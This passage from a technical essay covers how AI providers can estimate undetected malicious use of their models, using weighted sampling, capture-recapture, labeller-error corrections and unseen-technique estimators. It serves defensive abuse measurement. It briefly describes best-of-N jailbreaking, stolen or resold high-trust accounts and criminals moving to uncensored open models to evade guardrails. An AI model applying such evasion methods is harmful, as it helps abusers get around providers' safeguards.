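If ν is 1 and γ is 0, the selection probability is proportional to views, so the views cancel out and the estimate is the share of draws that violate the policy. Facebook (2019) also described this kind of sampling by views. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. In three policy areas, this yielded 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violating items per label as sampling by views alone.

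A sample with more violations can give a less precise estimate. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violating, and drew 10,000 labels with different values of γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than at γ = 1.

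Steep weighting gives a few items a lot of influence over the estimate. At a γ of 4, an item with a score of 0.9 is about 6,600 times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular item with a score of 0.1, so the low-scoring item counts about 6,600 times as much if it is sampled. The estimate then depends on whether a few such items happen to appear. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative, fell to around 1% of the number of labels.

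Liu derives that when a score is a calibrated probability, the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of that probability (multiplied by views, if prevalence is a share of views). In the running example, a conversation in the high band of classifier scores is about 2,500 times as likely to be malicious as one in the low band, so it should be about 50 times as likely to be sampled. The table compares three ways of drawing 10,000 labels from the three bands of the previous section.

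| Chance of selection | Malicious in sample | Of these, from the low band | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 10 | 2.0 | 3,160 |
| Proportional to the square root of the probability | 270 | 1.8 | 1,600 |
| Proportional to the probability | 2,690 | 0.4 | 3,160 |

The third method finds ten times as many malicious conversations as the second but has twice the standard error. Its standard error is no better than a simple random sample's, because it draws few conversations from the low band, which contains a fifth of the abuse. Pinterest's exponent of 1 doesn't contradict this, since its scores need not be calibrated. In the simulation, violating items scored 0.8 on average and benign ones 0.2, so an exponent of 1 made a violating item only about four times as likely to be drawn. A provider that used the same exponent with calibrated probabilities would gain nothing over a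 simple random sample.

An estimate that depends on a few low-scoring items can also look more precise than it is. With square-root weighting and 10,000 labels, the provider has about a one-in-six chance of finding no malicious conversations in the low band. It would then estimate about 8,000 malicious conversations in total with a standard error of around 500, and the usual 95% interval would exclude the true 10,000. By the rule of three, the low band could still contain up to about 3,400. Liu warns of this problem and reports that the stratified Wilson interval, which adds imaginary observations to each stratum, worked well for YouTube.

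Another safeguard is to draw part of the sample uniformly at random, regardless of score. Liu suggests between 10% and 50%. If 10% of draws are uniform, no item can count for more than ten times what it would in a simple random sample. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) uses the same method in database searches to avoid missing a whole group of relevant records that the model consistently scores low. Disguised abuse also gets consistently low scores, so the same safeguard applies to it.

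Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine the two approaches by weighting items within strata. In a test on breast cancer data, weighting by a poorly chosen score was slightly worse than simple random sampling, but adding strata made it about 65% more efficient. But on a set of handwritten digits, weighting alone did better than the combination.

Outdated scores harm this estimate less than they harm a corrected flag count. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in their simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval became 63% wider. The labels determine what counts as a violation and the selection probabilities are known exactly, so bad scores make the labeled sample less informative without biasing the estimate.

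### From views to conversations

Pinterest's system measures views of social media content, and an AI provider would have to change several parts of it. The simplest change is to the unit. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, so the number of views can be replaced by 1, which leaves

prevalence = sum of (label ÷ selection probability) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ selection probability)

This is prevalence by conversation. To estimate prevalence by message, the provider would sample and label individual messages, showing reviewers as much of the surrounding conversation as they need. Prevalence by account is harder to estimate. For a similar measure, the share of users who saw a violation, Dobi and colleagues suggest a two-stage design that samples users first, then samples what each one saw. But someone who abuses an AI service in one conversation out of 200 would usually look innocent in a sample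 of ten conversations. The provider would have to read far more of each account's history, or model how much abuse the sample had missed.

Each label would probably cost more, too. Pinterest's labeller judges an image or a few video frames with some text, but a reviewer of AI traffic may need a long transcript and the account's history. Even these may not reveal intent, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. The method also can't sample conversations that the provider doesn't keep or isn't allowed to read.

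### When the labeller makes mistakes

Samples of 100,000 are now practical because language models can do the labelling. Pinterest uses them to label between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each of three policy areas, and each label costs about 5% as much as human review. But the standard errors above hold only if every label is correct, and at low prevalence even a very good labeller makes enough mistakes to distort the estimate.

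Suppose the labeller in the running example recognises every malicious conversation but also wrongly marks 0.1% of benign ones as malicious. About half of its positives are then false, so the estimate is roughly double the true number. A larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't correct this error. With 105,000 random labels, the 95% interval would be about 20,000 ± 2,700. With ten times as many, it would be about 20,000 ± 850.

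Stratifying doesn't remove the error from the labeller's false positives either. If these are spread evenly over benign traffic, nearly all of them fall in the unflagged stratum because it is so large. They raise the estimate of missed abuse from 2,000 to about 11,900, which lowers the classifier's apparent sensitivity from 80% to 40%.

Missed abuse distorts the estimate less than false positives do. A labeller that overlooked 10% of malicious conversations would lower the estimate by 10%, whatever the prevalence. But people tend to miss more when there is less to find. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) studied this effect on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the cases were positive. Labellers missed fewer positives when they got feedback on practice cases with a more balanced mix of positives and negatives. Reviewers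 of unflagged conversations, of which one in 5,000 is malicious, may well miss more than those labellers did. A provider that tries the same remedy should check that it doesn't make reviewers too suspicious, because raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would add far more error to the estimate than the extra detections would remove.

The most practical remedy is to check the positives again. In a sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations, the labeller would mark about 120 as malicious, but only 20 of them would be. Experts could reread all 120 in a few days. Pinterest does something similar when its estimate jumps. It relabels the same items and sends experts the positives that most influence the estimate.

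Pinterest also applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the labeller's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is 0.01%. By the rule of three, confirming that a labeller is below the threshold would take about 30,000 expert-checked benign items with no false positives.

Rereading conversations can correct careless labelling mistakes, but it doesn't resolve real ambiguity. In the running example, a labeller that marked all 16,000 dual-use conversations as malicious would double the estimate without making a careless mistake, and an expert who reread them might well agree with the labels. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are also typically borderline and rarely benign.

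Changing the labeller can change the reported rate of abuse even when the actual rate stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. At a prevalence of 0.05%, roughly Facebook's 2021 estimate for hate speech, a new labeller with a false positive rate 0.01 percentage points higher would raise the reported figure by 20%. OpenAI similarly warned that its estimates of users in distress could change materially as its methods improved. A company can measure this effect by having the old and new labellers label the same sample, and can publish both figures for the period in which it switches.

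## Estimating what every detector missed

A random sample of 100,000 conversations from the running example contains only about 100 malicious ones, while the provider's detectors find thousands every day. Capture-recapture uses those detections to estimate the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two or more lists of its known members. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and later check how many animals in a new catch carry tags. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers have also used it to count software faults and the academic articles on a topic.

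### Two lists

Suppose the provider in the running example replaces its classifier with two detectors. A text detector flags conversations based on their content, and an account detector flags conversations from accounts with suspicious sign-up or payment details. Reviewers check every flag and remove the false ones, which leaves 6,000 malicious conversations on the text detector's list and 2,000 on the account detector's list. Of these, 1,200 are on both lists.

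The account detector found 1,200 of the 6,000 conversations on the other list, or 20%. If it is equally good at finding the ones that the text detector missed, then its 2,000 are 20% of all malicious conversations, and the total is 10,000. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

total = (length of one list × length of the other) ÷ overlap

The two detectors found 6,800 different conversations between them, so on this estimate 3,200 escaped both.

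The formula breaks down if the overlap is zero, and it tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small. Chapman's correction deals with most of this by adding a few ones:

total = (length of one list + 1) × (length of the other + 1) ÷ (overlap + 1) − 1

Chapman's version barely changes the estimate for lists this long, giving 9,997, but it matters a lot for short lists. With 30 cases on one list and 10 on the other, an overlap of one gives 300 by the original formula and about 170 by Chapman's. If there is no overlap, the original formula gives infinity and Chapman's gives 340. Chapman's version can still be slightly low when cases are very scarce. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a population with 50 true cases, using a 10% random sample as one of the lists, and got an average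 estimate of 46.

In the running example, Chapman's estimate has a standard error of about 160 conversations, compared with 530 for the stratified sample in the previous section, even though that sample needed 105,000 labels. But the standard error of Chapman's estimate covers only chance variation in the overlap. The table shows what the provider would calculate if the same two detectors overlapped more or less than independent ones would. The true total is 10,000 in every row.

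| Overlap | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 8,000 | 7,800 to 8,200 |
| 1,200 | 10,000 | 9,700 to 10,300 |
| 600 | 20,000 | 18,700 to 21,200 |

Two of the three intervals are badly wrong, and the one that is too low is also the narrowest.

### Five assumptions

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is right on average only if five conditions hold, all of which can fail for AI traffic: the population is closed, the lists are matched correctly, the lists contain no false positives, the lists are independent, and every case has the same chance of being caught.

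A population is closed if nothing enters or leaves it while the lists are being made. Accounts fit this definition poorly because providers ban them and abusers open new ones. Conversations fit it better, but a detector that blocks a conversation as it happens can remove it before another detector checks it. If the text detector removed half of the 1,200 conversations this way that both would have found, the overlap would fall to 600, the account detector's list to 1,400, and the estimate would rise to 14,000. A provider can avoid this by running both detectors over the same stored logs.

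Matching is easy when both lists record conversation IDs, but much harder if one list comes from user reports or from another company that knows the same person under another name. Every missed match makes the overlap too small and the estimate too large. If the provider failed to match a fifth of the 1,200 that appear on both lists, its estimate would rise to 12,500.

There is a way to do without matching altogether. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, consider two inspectors who each report only how many defects they found in each item. Items with more defects tend to give both inspectors higher counts, and the strength of that relationship is enough to estimate the total:

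average defects per item = (average count of one inspector × average count of the other) ÷ covariance of the two counts

If the provider split its day into 1,000 batches with an average of 10 malicious conversations each, the detectors would average 6 and 2 per batch, the covariance would be about 1.2, and the estimate would be the correct 10 per batch. However, the standard error would be around 1,000 conversations instead of 160. The method also assumes that the number of malicious conversations varies between batches only by chance, following a Poisson distribution. Attack campaigns come in bursts, and if these doubled the variance, the estimate would be half the true number.

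False positives also inflate the total. If the text detector's list included 6,000 benign conversations as well as its 6,000 malicious ones, and the account detector flagged none of the benign ones, the estimate would double to 20,000. Outside lists have the same problem. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016), which drew on several public feeds of phishing and malware sites, notes that all such feeds contain false positives.

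The last two assumptions are the hardest to satisfy, and they usually fail together. Suppose half of the malicious conversations come from careless attackers, who write openly and pay with stolen cards, and half from careful ones, who disguise both their messages and their payments.

| Attackers | Malicious conversations | Found by text detector | Found by account detector | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
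| Careless | 5,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Careful | 5,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Within each group the detectors are independent, and the formula gives the correct 5,000. For the whole population it gives 8,000, which is 20% too low, because both detectors are better at catching the same careless people. This happens even though they share no training data and look at completely different evidence.

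Detectors that do share training data are likely to be worse, because classifiers that learned from the same past attacks tend to miss the same new ones. The language models in Kohli's panel shared errors similarly, although their task was unrelated to abuse. In the extreme case, where the account detector finds only what the text detector has already found, the overlap is 2,000 and the estimate is 6,000, so the provider would conclude that it had missed nothing.

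Specialised detectors cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose that 7,500 of the 10,000 malicious conversations are about phishing and 2,500 are about malware, as in an earlier example. One detector catches 80% of the phishing and none of the malware, while the other catches 10% of the phishing and half of the malware. Their lists again have 6,000 and 2,000 conversations, but only 600 appear on both, so the estimate is 20,000. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer for phishing (7,500) but no answer for malware, which only one detector can find.

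A small overlap between the two detectors' lists can mean that a lot of abuse goes undetected or that the detectors look for different things, and the lists alone don't show which. Abuse that neither detector can catch doesn't affect the estimate. If a provider estimates that there are 10,000 malicious conversations, another 10,000 that look ordinary to both detectors wouldn't change the lists, their overlap, or the estimate.

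### Three or more lists

With three lists, every case falls into one of eight cells, according to which lists it is on. Seven can be counted, and the eighth, which holds the cases on no list, must be estimated. Most analysts use a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of the expected count in each cell as a sum of terms: a baseline, one for each list, one for each pair of lists, and one for all three together. The pair terms allow two lists to overlap more or less than independent lists would, so a three-list model can correct for some of the dependence that biases a two-list estimate.

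But there are eight terms and only seven counts, so the analyst has to fix at least one term by assumption. The usual choice is to set the three-way term to zero, meaning that the dependence between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases off it. The missing count is then

missing = (only A × only B × only C × all three) ÷ (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how much the choice of model matters. It estimates the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels from a fieldwork study, the records of two drug treatment centres, and the records of a crisis centre with a night shelter. The three sources recorded 306 different people.

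| Where they appeared | People |
|---|---|
| Fieldwork only | 89 |
| Treatment only | 103 |
| Crisis centre only | 21 |
| Fieldwork and treatment | 24 |
| Fieldwork and crisis centre | 29 |
| Treatment and crisis centre | 13 |
| All three | 27 |

The formula gives about 574 unseen people, for a total of 880 (95% interval 505 to 1,835). Assuming that all three lists are independent gives a total of 439, and other three-list models gave totals as low as 370. The fieldwork and crisis centre lists alone gave 272, fewer than the 306 people already known. These two lists evidently overlap far more than independent lists would.

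Analysts often pick the model that fits best after a penalty for complexity, which here would give a total of 688. But fit can't determine the total, because it measures only how well a model reproduces the seven observed counts, and any number of unseen people is compatible with those counts given a suitable three-way term. When Sun and colleagues simulated the procedure with one common criterion, the chosen model's 95% interval contained the true total at most about 80% of the time. A fourth list would provide 15 counts for 16 terms, which is still one too few.

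Their alternative is to assume limits on the dependence and report every total consistent with those limits. If the three-way term lies between −1 and 1, the estimate of 574 unseen people becomes a range of 211 to 1,562. With sampling error included, the interval for the total is 375 to 4,608.

They also tried limits on the odds ratio for each pair of lists, which is the odds of being on one list for people who are on the other, divided by the odds for people who aren't. It is 1 for independent lists and higher for lists that tend to catch the same people. The Brussels lists seemed likely to catch the same people, partly because the fieldwork had recruited its first participants through treatment centres and needle exchanges. Odds ratios between 1 and 10 gave an interval of 454 to 1,284. Odds ratios between 1 and 3 gave a narrower interval of 425 to 617, but the counts contradict those limits.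 The odds ratio for the fieldwork and treatment lists is at least 1 only if there are at least 553 people, and the odds ratio for the fieldwork and crisis centre lists is at most 3 only if there are no more than 409. A narrow interval may therefore mean that the limits are wrong.

With two lists the calculation is simple enough to do by hand:

total = cases found + odds ratio × (found only by one × found only by the other) ÷ overlap

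For the careless and careful attackers, the total is 6,500 + odds ratio × 1,500. An odds ratio between 1 and 3 gives a total between 8,000 and 11,000, which includes the true 10,000 (the actual odds ratio is about 2.3). If the provider can't rule out an odds ratio of 10, the upper limit becomes 21,500. The lists contain no information about where to set the limit, so the provider has to judge it from how similar the detectors are.

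### Phishing sites and blocklists

Security researchers have tried capture-recapture on other kinds of abuse. *Risky Business* (2019), a study of companies' security, mentions earlier work that used it to estimate the size of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) applied it to phishing, using two major reports of phishing sites over 80 days.

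Weaver and Collins's main difficulty was deciding what counted as one case. Phishers hide on other people's machines and alter their web addresses to get past filters, so one operation can appear under many addresses. Weaver and Collins therefore grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike into scams, and separately counted netblocks, which are runs of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. They estimated that the reports captured about 40% of the scams but 80% of the netblocks. That means the reports missed about 150 scams for every 100 they captured, but only 25 netblocks for every 100, so the estimate depends heavily on the unit counted. They also warn that a report may over-represent certain classes of phishing. If both reports over-represented the same classes, the true capture rates were lower.

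Blocklists, which network defenders use to block known malicious domains and addresses, look ideal for this method because there are so many of them. *Blacklist Ecosystem Analysis* (Metcalf and Spring, 2015) compared dozens of lists between 2012 and 2014. In the final 15 months, 18 lists of domains contained 30.8 million different names, and 96.16% of those names appeared on only one list. The share was lower for 67 lists of internet addresses, at 82%, partly because different machines can use the same address over time.

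Because the lists overlap so little, a naive capture-recapture estimate of the number of unlisted domains would be enormous. Metcalf and Spring attribute the small overlap to specialisation, with each list following a particular kind of malicious behaviour through its own detection method and its own view of the internet. Some lists may also overlap because they copy each other or use similar search methods. Of the 1.2 million domains on more than one list, 68% were shared by pairs in which one list tended to publish them before the other. Since specialisation reduces overlap and copying increases it, it is hard to tell whether an estimate would be too high or too low. The overlap also depends on what is matched. Two lists of internet addresses had little in common, but the domains hosted at those addresses overlapped by more than 99%.

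Metcalf and Spring left open how complete blocklists are and suggested that extended capture-recapture methods might help answer the question. No AI provider appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the abuse on its service. That may be for the best, because estimates based on two ordinary detectors can be badly misleading, but providers could safely use one version of the method.

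### Making one list a random sample

The independence assumption fails because detectors find some attacks more easily than others. A random sample avoids this problem. If the provider draws 1% of its traffic at random, without regard to what the detectors found, a malicious conversation that every detector missed has the same 1% chance of being in the sample as one that they all caught. The provider therefore doesn't have to assume independence, because the random draw ensures it.

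Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, developed this design for counting cancer recurrences. They call the random list an anchor stream, and the estimate is

total = precision × flags + newly found cases ÷ sampling rate

The first part is the number of real cases among the flagged items. The second is the number of cases that no detector flagged, estimated by scaling up the ones found in the anchor sample. The anchor sample can also be used to estimate precision, since it will include some flagged items.

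In the example with careless and careful attackers, the detectors' combined list has 6,500 confirmed cases. A 1% anchor sample would contain about 35 of the 3,500 that both missed, so the estimated total is 6,500 + 35 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000. With the phishing and malware detectors, the combined list has 7,400 cases and the sample would contain about 26 new ones, which again gives 10,000. Because the detectors are pooled into one list, the dependence between them doesn't affect the estimate. In the first example, the standard error is about 590, compared with 990 for the anchor sample alone.

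Ge and colleagues tried the method on 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported recurrences in 83 of them. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, including 17 that the hospitals had not reported. Hospitals had reported recurrences in 17 of the 200 patients, and 14 of those patients really had one, so the precision of the reports was 82%. The estimate was 68 real cases among the reported patients and 88 among the others, or 156 in total. Chapman's formula, which treats every report as correct, gave 178.

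False flags can distort the estimate much more than that. In simulations with 100 true cases, Chapman's estimate averaged 138 when the flags had a precision of 72%, and 255 when it was 39%. False flags lengthen one list but never appear in the overlap, because the reviewers of the anchor sample reject them, so the estimate is too high by a factor of roughly one divided by the precision. The original classifier in the running example has a precision of 13.8%, so combining its raw flags with a 1% anchor sample in the Lincoln-Petersen formula would give about 72,000 malicious conversations instead of 10,000.

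The anchor formula removes this bias, but it can't make poor flags informative. In the simulation with the lowest precision, 33%, its estimates varied about as much as those from the random sample alone. The gain is also small with the original classifier. The standard error falls only from 990 to about 940, mostly because the sample includes too few flagged conversations to measure precision well. Labelling extra flagged conversations solves this problem and turns the design into the stratified sample described earlier. If a provider already has a random sample, the anchor design is mainly a way to use the cases its detectors have found and its reviewers have confirmed.

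Doerfler and colleagues refined the method in 2025 for cases where the anchor sample is a large part of the population. They reanalyzed the same patients using hospital reports that reviewers had validated, and estimated 161.5 recurrences with a 95% interval of 130 to 204. Chapman's formula gave nearly the same total, 159, but a wider interval of 120 to 263. The new interval was narrower partly because the method corrects for having sampled almost a fifth of the patients. With a 1% sample of AI traffic, that correction would shrink the standard error by only half a percent.

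Both papers treat the review of the anchor sample as the truth, but the Atlanta data gives some reason to doubt it. Fifteen patients in the sample had hospital reports that reviewers had already validated, yet the anchor reviewers, following the same protocol, decided that three of them had not had a recurrence. Verdicts on intent are probably less consistent than verdicts on cancer. With a 1% sampling rate, each benign conversation that reviewers wrongly count as a newly found case adds 100 to the estimated total.

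### Kinds of abuse that nobody has seen

A provider may also want to know how many kinds of abuse it has yet to discover. For example, reviewers might sort the 100 malicious conversations in a random sample by technique and find 25 techniques, eight of which appear once and two twice.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next malicious conversation uses an unseen technique is

chance of something new = techniques seen once ÷ conversations examined

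which is 8%. The reasoning is that if we took any one of the 100 conversations out of the sample, its technique would be new to the other 99 in exactly eight cases.

Chao's estimator, from 1984, concerns the number of unseen techniques:

unseen techniques ≥ (techniques seen once)² ÷ (2 × techniques seen twice)

This gives at least 16 more techniques, for a total of at least 41. The estimate is a lower bound because any number of techniques could be too rare to appear in a sample of 100.

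Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the Good-Turing estimate to software testing. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1%, and the true chance of encountering an undiscovered defect averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was at or above the true chance in only 57% of runs, so a provider should not treat a single estimate as a guaranteed upper limit.

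They also point out that the data has to record every encounter with a defect, including repeats. If a provider removed duplicates before counting, every technique would appear once, and the estimated chance that the next one is new would be 100%. The source of the sample also matters. If the 100 conversations were all ones that a detector had flagged, 8% would be the chance that the next conversation it flags uses a new technique, and the estimate would exclude techniques that the detector can't catch.

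The answer also depends on how finely reviewers divide the techniques. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used related methods to find gaps in the data behind machine learning systems. Splitting 14 physical activities into 78 more specific states increased the share of the data that fell into states with few examples. Similarly, reviewers who use categories as broad as "phishing" would soon stop finding new ones, but those who use categories as narrow as "phishing that imitates a particular bank in a particular language" might keep finding new ones for years.

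Chao's bound can fail for the same reason as Lincoln-Petersen. When lists specialise, many domains appear on only one of them, however complete the lists are together. Applied to the counts of domains on one and on two of Metcalf and Spring's blocklists, the formula gives a "minimum" of about 560 million unlisted domains, 18 times the number listed.

Neither estimate measures the volume of abuse. If attackers sent twice as many malicious conversations in the same mix of techniques, the estimates from a sample of 100 would still be an 8% chance that the next one uses an unseen technique and at least 16 unseen techniques. To estimate volume, the provider has to multiply the 8% by a total number of malicious conversations obtained by another method. If that total is 10,000 a day, about 800 use techniques missing from the sample. Those 800 could be spread over 16 techniques or 500, and one technique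 could account for most of them.

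## Malicious use that the logs do not show

If every label is correct, a random sample can accurately estimate prevalence in the sampling frame, the traffic that the provider can draw from. Some traffic never enters the frame because the provider deletes it immediately or another company holds it. Other malicious traffic is in the frame but looks innocent, and some misuse happens on models that nobody monitors. A larger sample doesn't fix any of these problems.

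### Traffic that the provider doesn't keep

Business customers often ask for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI keeps API content for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers can opt out. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data in some countries, such as Japan or Britain, must first get approval for one of these opt-outs, so the logs probably under-represent customers outside the United States.

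By contrast, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, which the company can't connect if it deletes the traffic immediately.

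Many customers in regulated industries found the data retention rule difficult, and in September Anthropic partly relaxed it. Eligible customers may use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 without retention for a limited time, in their own internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for these models, although Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a reversal.

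The traffic available for sampling also depends on where the customer buys the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS stores all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days, except traffic from customers with a temporary exemption, and doesn't share it with Anthropic. On Google Cloud, customers must agree to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. For most OpenAI models, Bedrock keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Google Cloud has a similar rule for most of Google's own models, and it exempts customers with a Master Agreement by default. Logs that contain only flagged traffic can't show how much abuse the classifier missed.

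Missing traffic always lowers the count of malicious conversations, but it can raise or lower the estimated prevalence. Suppose that 2,000,000 of the 10,000,000 conversations in the running example come from customers with zero retention, and that 1,000 of those are malicious. A perfect sample of the other 8,000,000 would give an estimate of 9,000 malicious conversations, which is 10% too low. The estimated prevalence would be 0.1125%, above the true 0.1%, because a smaller share of the missing traffic is malicious.

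A malicious share estimated from the logs is probably too high more often than too low, because customers with zero retention are mostly companies that the provider has vetted. But Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from enterprise customers, which is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of retention responsible for their own users' conduct, and a company with a public chatbot may know very little about its users.

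### Deletion before anyone looks

Retention windows cause a different error, which pushes the estimate down. Suppose a fraud operation runs for 60 days and its conversations look harmless until someone connects them. With 30-day retention, the provider can never see more than half of the operation at once, and it may already have labelled the early conversations benign and deleted them. Longer windows, such as the 55 days that Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives for the Gemini API, help a little.

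Old archives have the opposite bias, because providers tend to keep suspicious material longer. Anthropic, for example, can keep data for more than 30 days if it is the subject of a safety investigation. If the provider in the running example deleted everything after a month except the 57,950 flagged conversations, 13.8% of what remained would be malicious. Treating a sample of that archive as ordinary traffic would overestimate the prevalence by a factor of 138. Drawing a random sample every day and labelling it promptly avoids this problem, although reviewers still can't use evidence that emerges later.

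### Traffic that people may not read

A provider's staff may not be allowed to read the conversations it stores. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the rules for organisations that lost zero retention in June. By default, no Anthropic employee can read their conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged something. Such rules protect privacy, but they make it hard to have people label 100,000 unflagged conversations.

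Newer systems further restrict what the provider's staff can read. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring sends its flags to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Customers can share the content to appeal or to help investigate abuse. Cases shared for an appeal probably include unusually many false alarms, so an estimate based on them would understate the classifier's precision.

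A language model could still label a random sample of conversations that people aren't allowed to read. OpenAI's terms for one of its API endpoints already allow the company to keep a sample of requests for automated safety review. But if experts can't reread the conversations that the labelling model marks as malicious, the provider has to estimate the model's error rates from traffic that people can read, which may be quite different. Microsoft warns its Azure OpenAI customers that detection may be less accurate without human review.

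### Access in someone else's name

Traffic from resold or stolen access appears in the logs but is attributed to the wrong person. Rapid7, a security company, reports that stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys are sold on underground markets. ThreatDown, another security company, found that some of the most active malicious AI tools run on models rented from mainstream providers. The provider then sees a single customer, the company behind the tool, instead of everyone who uses it.

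The effect depends on whether the provider counts accounts or conversations. If 50 criminals use one reseller's account, the provider counts one abusive account where it would otherwise count 50. Prevalence by conversation stays the same if reviewers can judge each conversation from its text. They often can't when the conversation is about security testing, because the verdict may depend on whether the account has authorisation. ReliaQuest's *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* (2026) gives prices of $140 to $600 for "higher-trust" accounts, including some meant for vetted security teams. A criminal who buys one of these looks like an authorised tester, so the estimate is too low.

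Splitting up the work can also raise or lower the estimate. Attackers who divide a project among several accounts or providers may send each one only ordinary-looking questions, in which case the providers' combined count of malicious conversations is zero. But in best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic gives as an example of an attack that shows only across many requests, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A count by request would record hundreds of malicious requests for a single attempt.

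### Abusers who move to other models

People whom a provider refuses or bans can go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. For example, they can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider keeps logs. If half of the abuse in the running example moved there, the service's prevalence would fall from 0.1% to 0.05%. A good sample would show that fall correctly, even though the total amount of abuse in the world hadn't changed. A provider's prevalence may also rise because a competitor has tightened its rules.

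How many criminals have moved to uncensored open-weight models is much less certain than some headlines suggest. In June 2026, Antipov (2026) wrote that attackers were switching to such models, in an article titled *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini* ("Hackers are boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse"). The article relies on a press release from the American security company ReliaQuest (2026), which says that criminal preference "has shifted" to models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. The release mentions Claude, Grok and ChatGPT as models that frustrate criminals, but not Gemini.

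ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, the research behind the release, is more cautious. It says that the preference "appears to be shifting" and that the leading commercial models still appeal to criminals who want better output. Its evidence is forum posts, a few of which it quotes. It doesn't say how many posts or forums the researchers read or how they chose them, so it can't be used to estimate what share of criminals have moved.

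The press release quotes a forum user who called the smartest model useless if you can't bypass its restrictions. In the longer version, however, the same user says the only stable option is vetted access to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, both commercial models, which is evidence against a move to open models. ReliaQuest's material is decent evidence that guardrails annoy some criminals and that some of them use open models, but it is weak evidence of a general move and no evidence of a boycott.

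Studies that do report counts disagree, partly because they count different things. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) analysed over 7,400 underground posts about AI and found that more than 77% were about getting around the restrictions on public models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found that 62.5% of the listings about language models promoted applications built on uncensored ones. Neither figure measures use. People whose local model does whatever they ask have little reason to seek help with jailbreaks, and sellers have a strong incentive to advertise their product as uncensored.

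*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic study of cybercrime forums, found that discussion had turned to jailbreaks for offline open-source models, which don't change and so can't be patched against a known trick. It also found that these models were slower, needed a lot of computing power and produced far worse results. Driving malicious users to them can therefore reduce harm without reducing the number of attempts, as ReliaQuest argues in favour of guardrails. This benefit shrinks as open models improve. According to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), they were approaching the leading commercial models in cyber capability by July.

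### What honeypots count

Outsiders can see some of the activity around self-hosted models by running honeypots, which are decoy servers that look exposed and record who tries to use or attack them. The security company GreyNoise ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, and captured 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

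Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of those sessions, or 88%, within eleven days. The prompts were harmless, most often "hi", and tested which models would answer. GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was looking for misconfigured proxy servers that would give access to commercial models. It thought security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind a second campaign, which tried to make the servers contact outside addresses.

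Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported that honeypot logs at SANS, a security training organisation, contained many requests with that question. The question was also the second most common prompt in GreyNoise's data. Stevens thought the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to attack.

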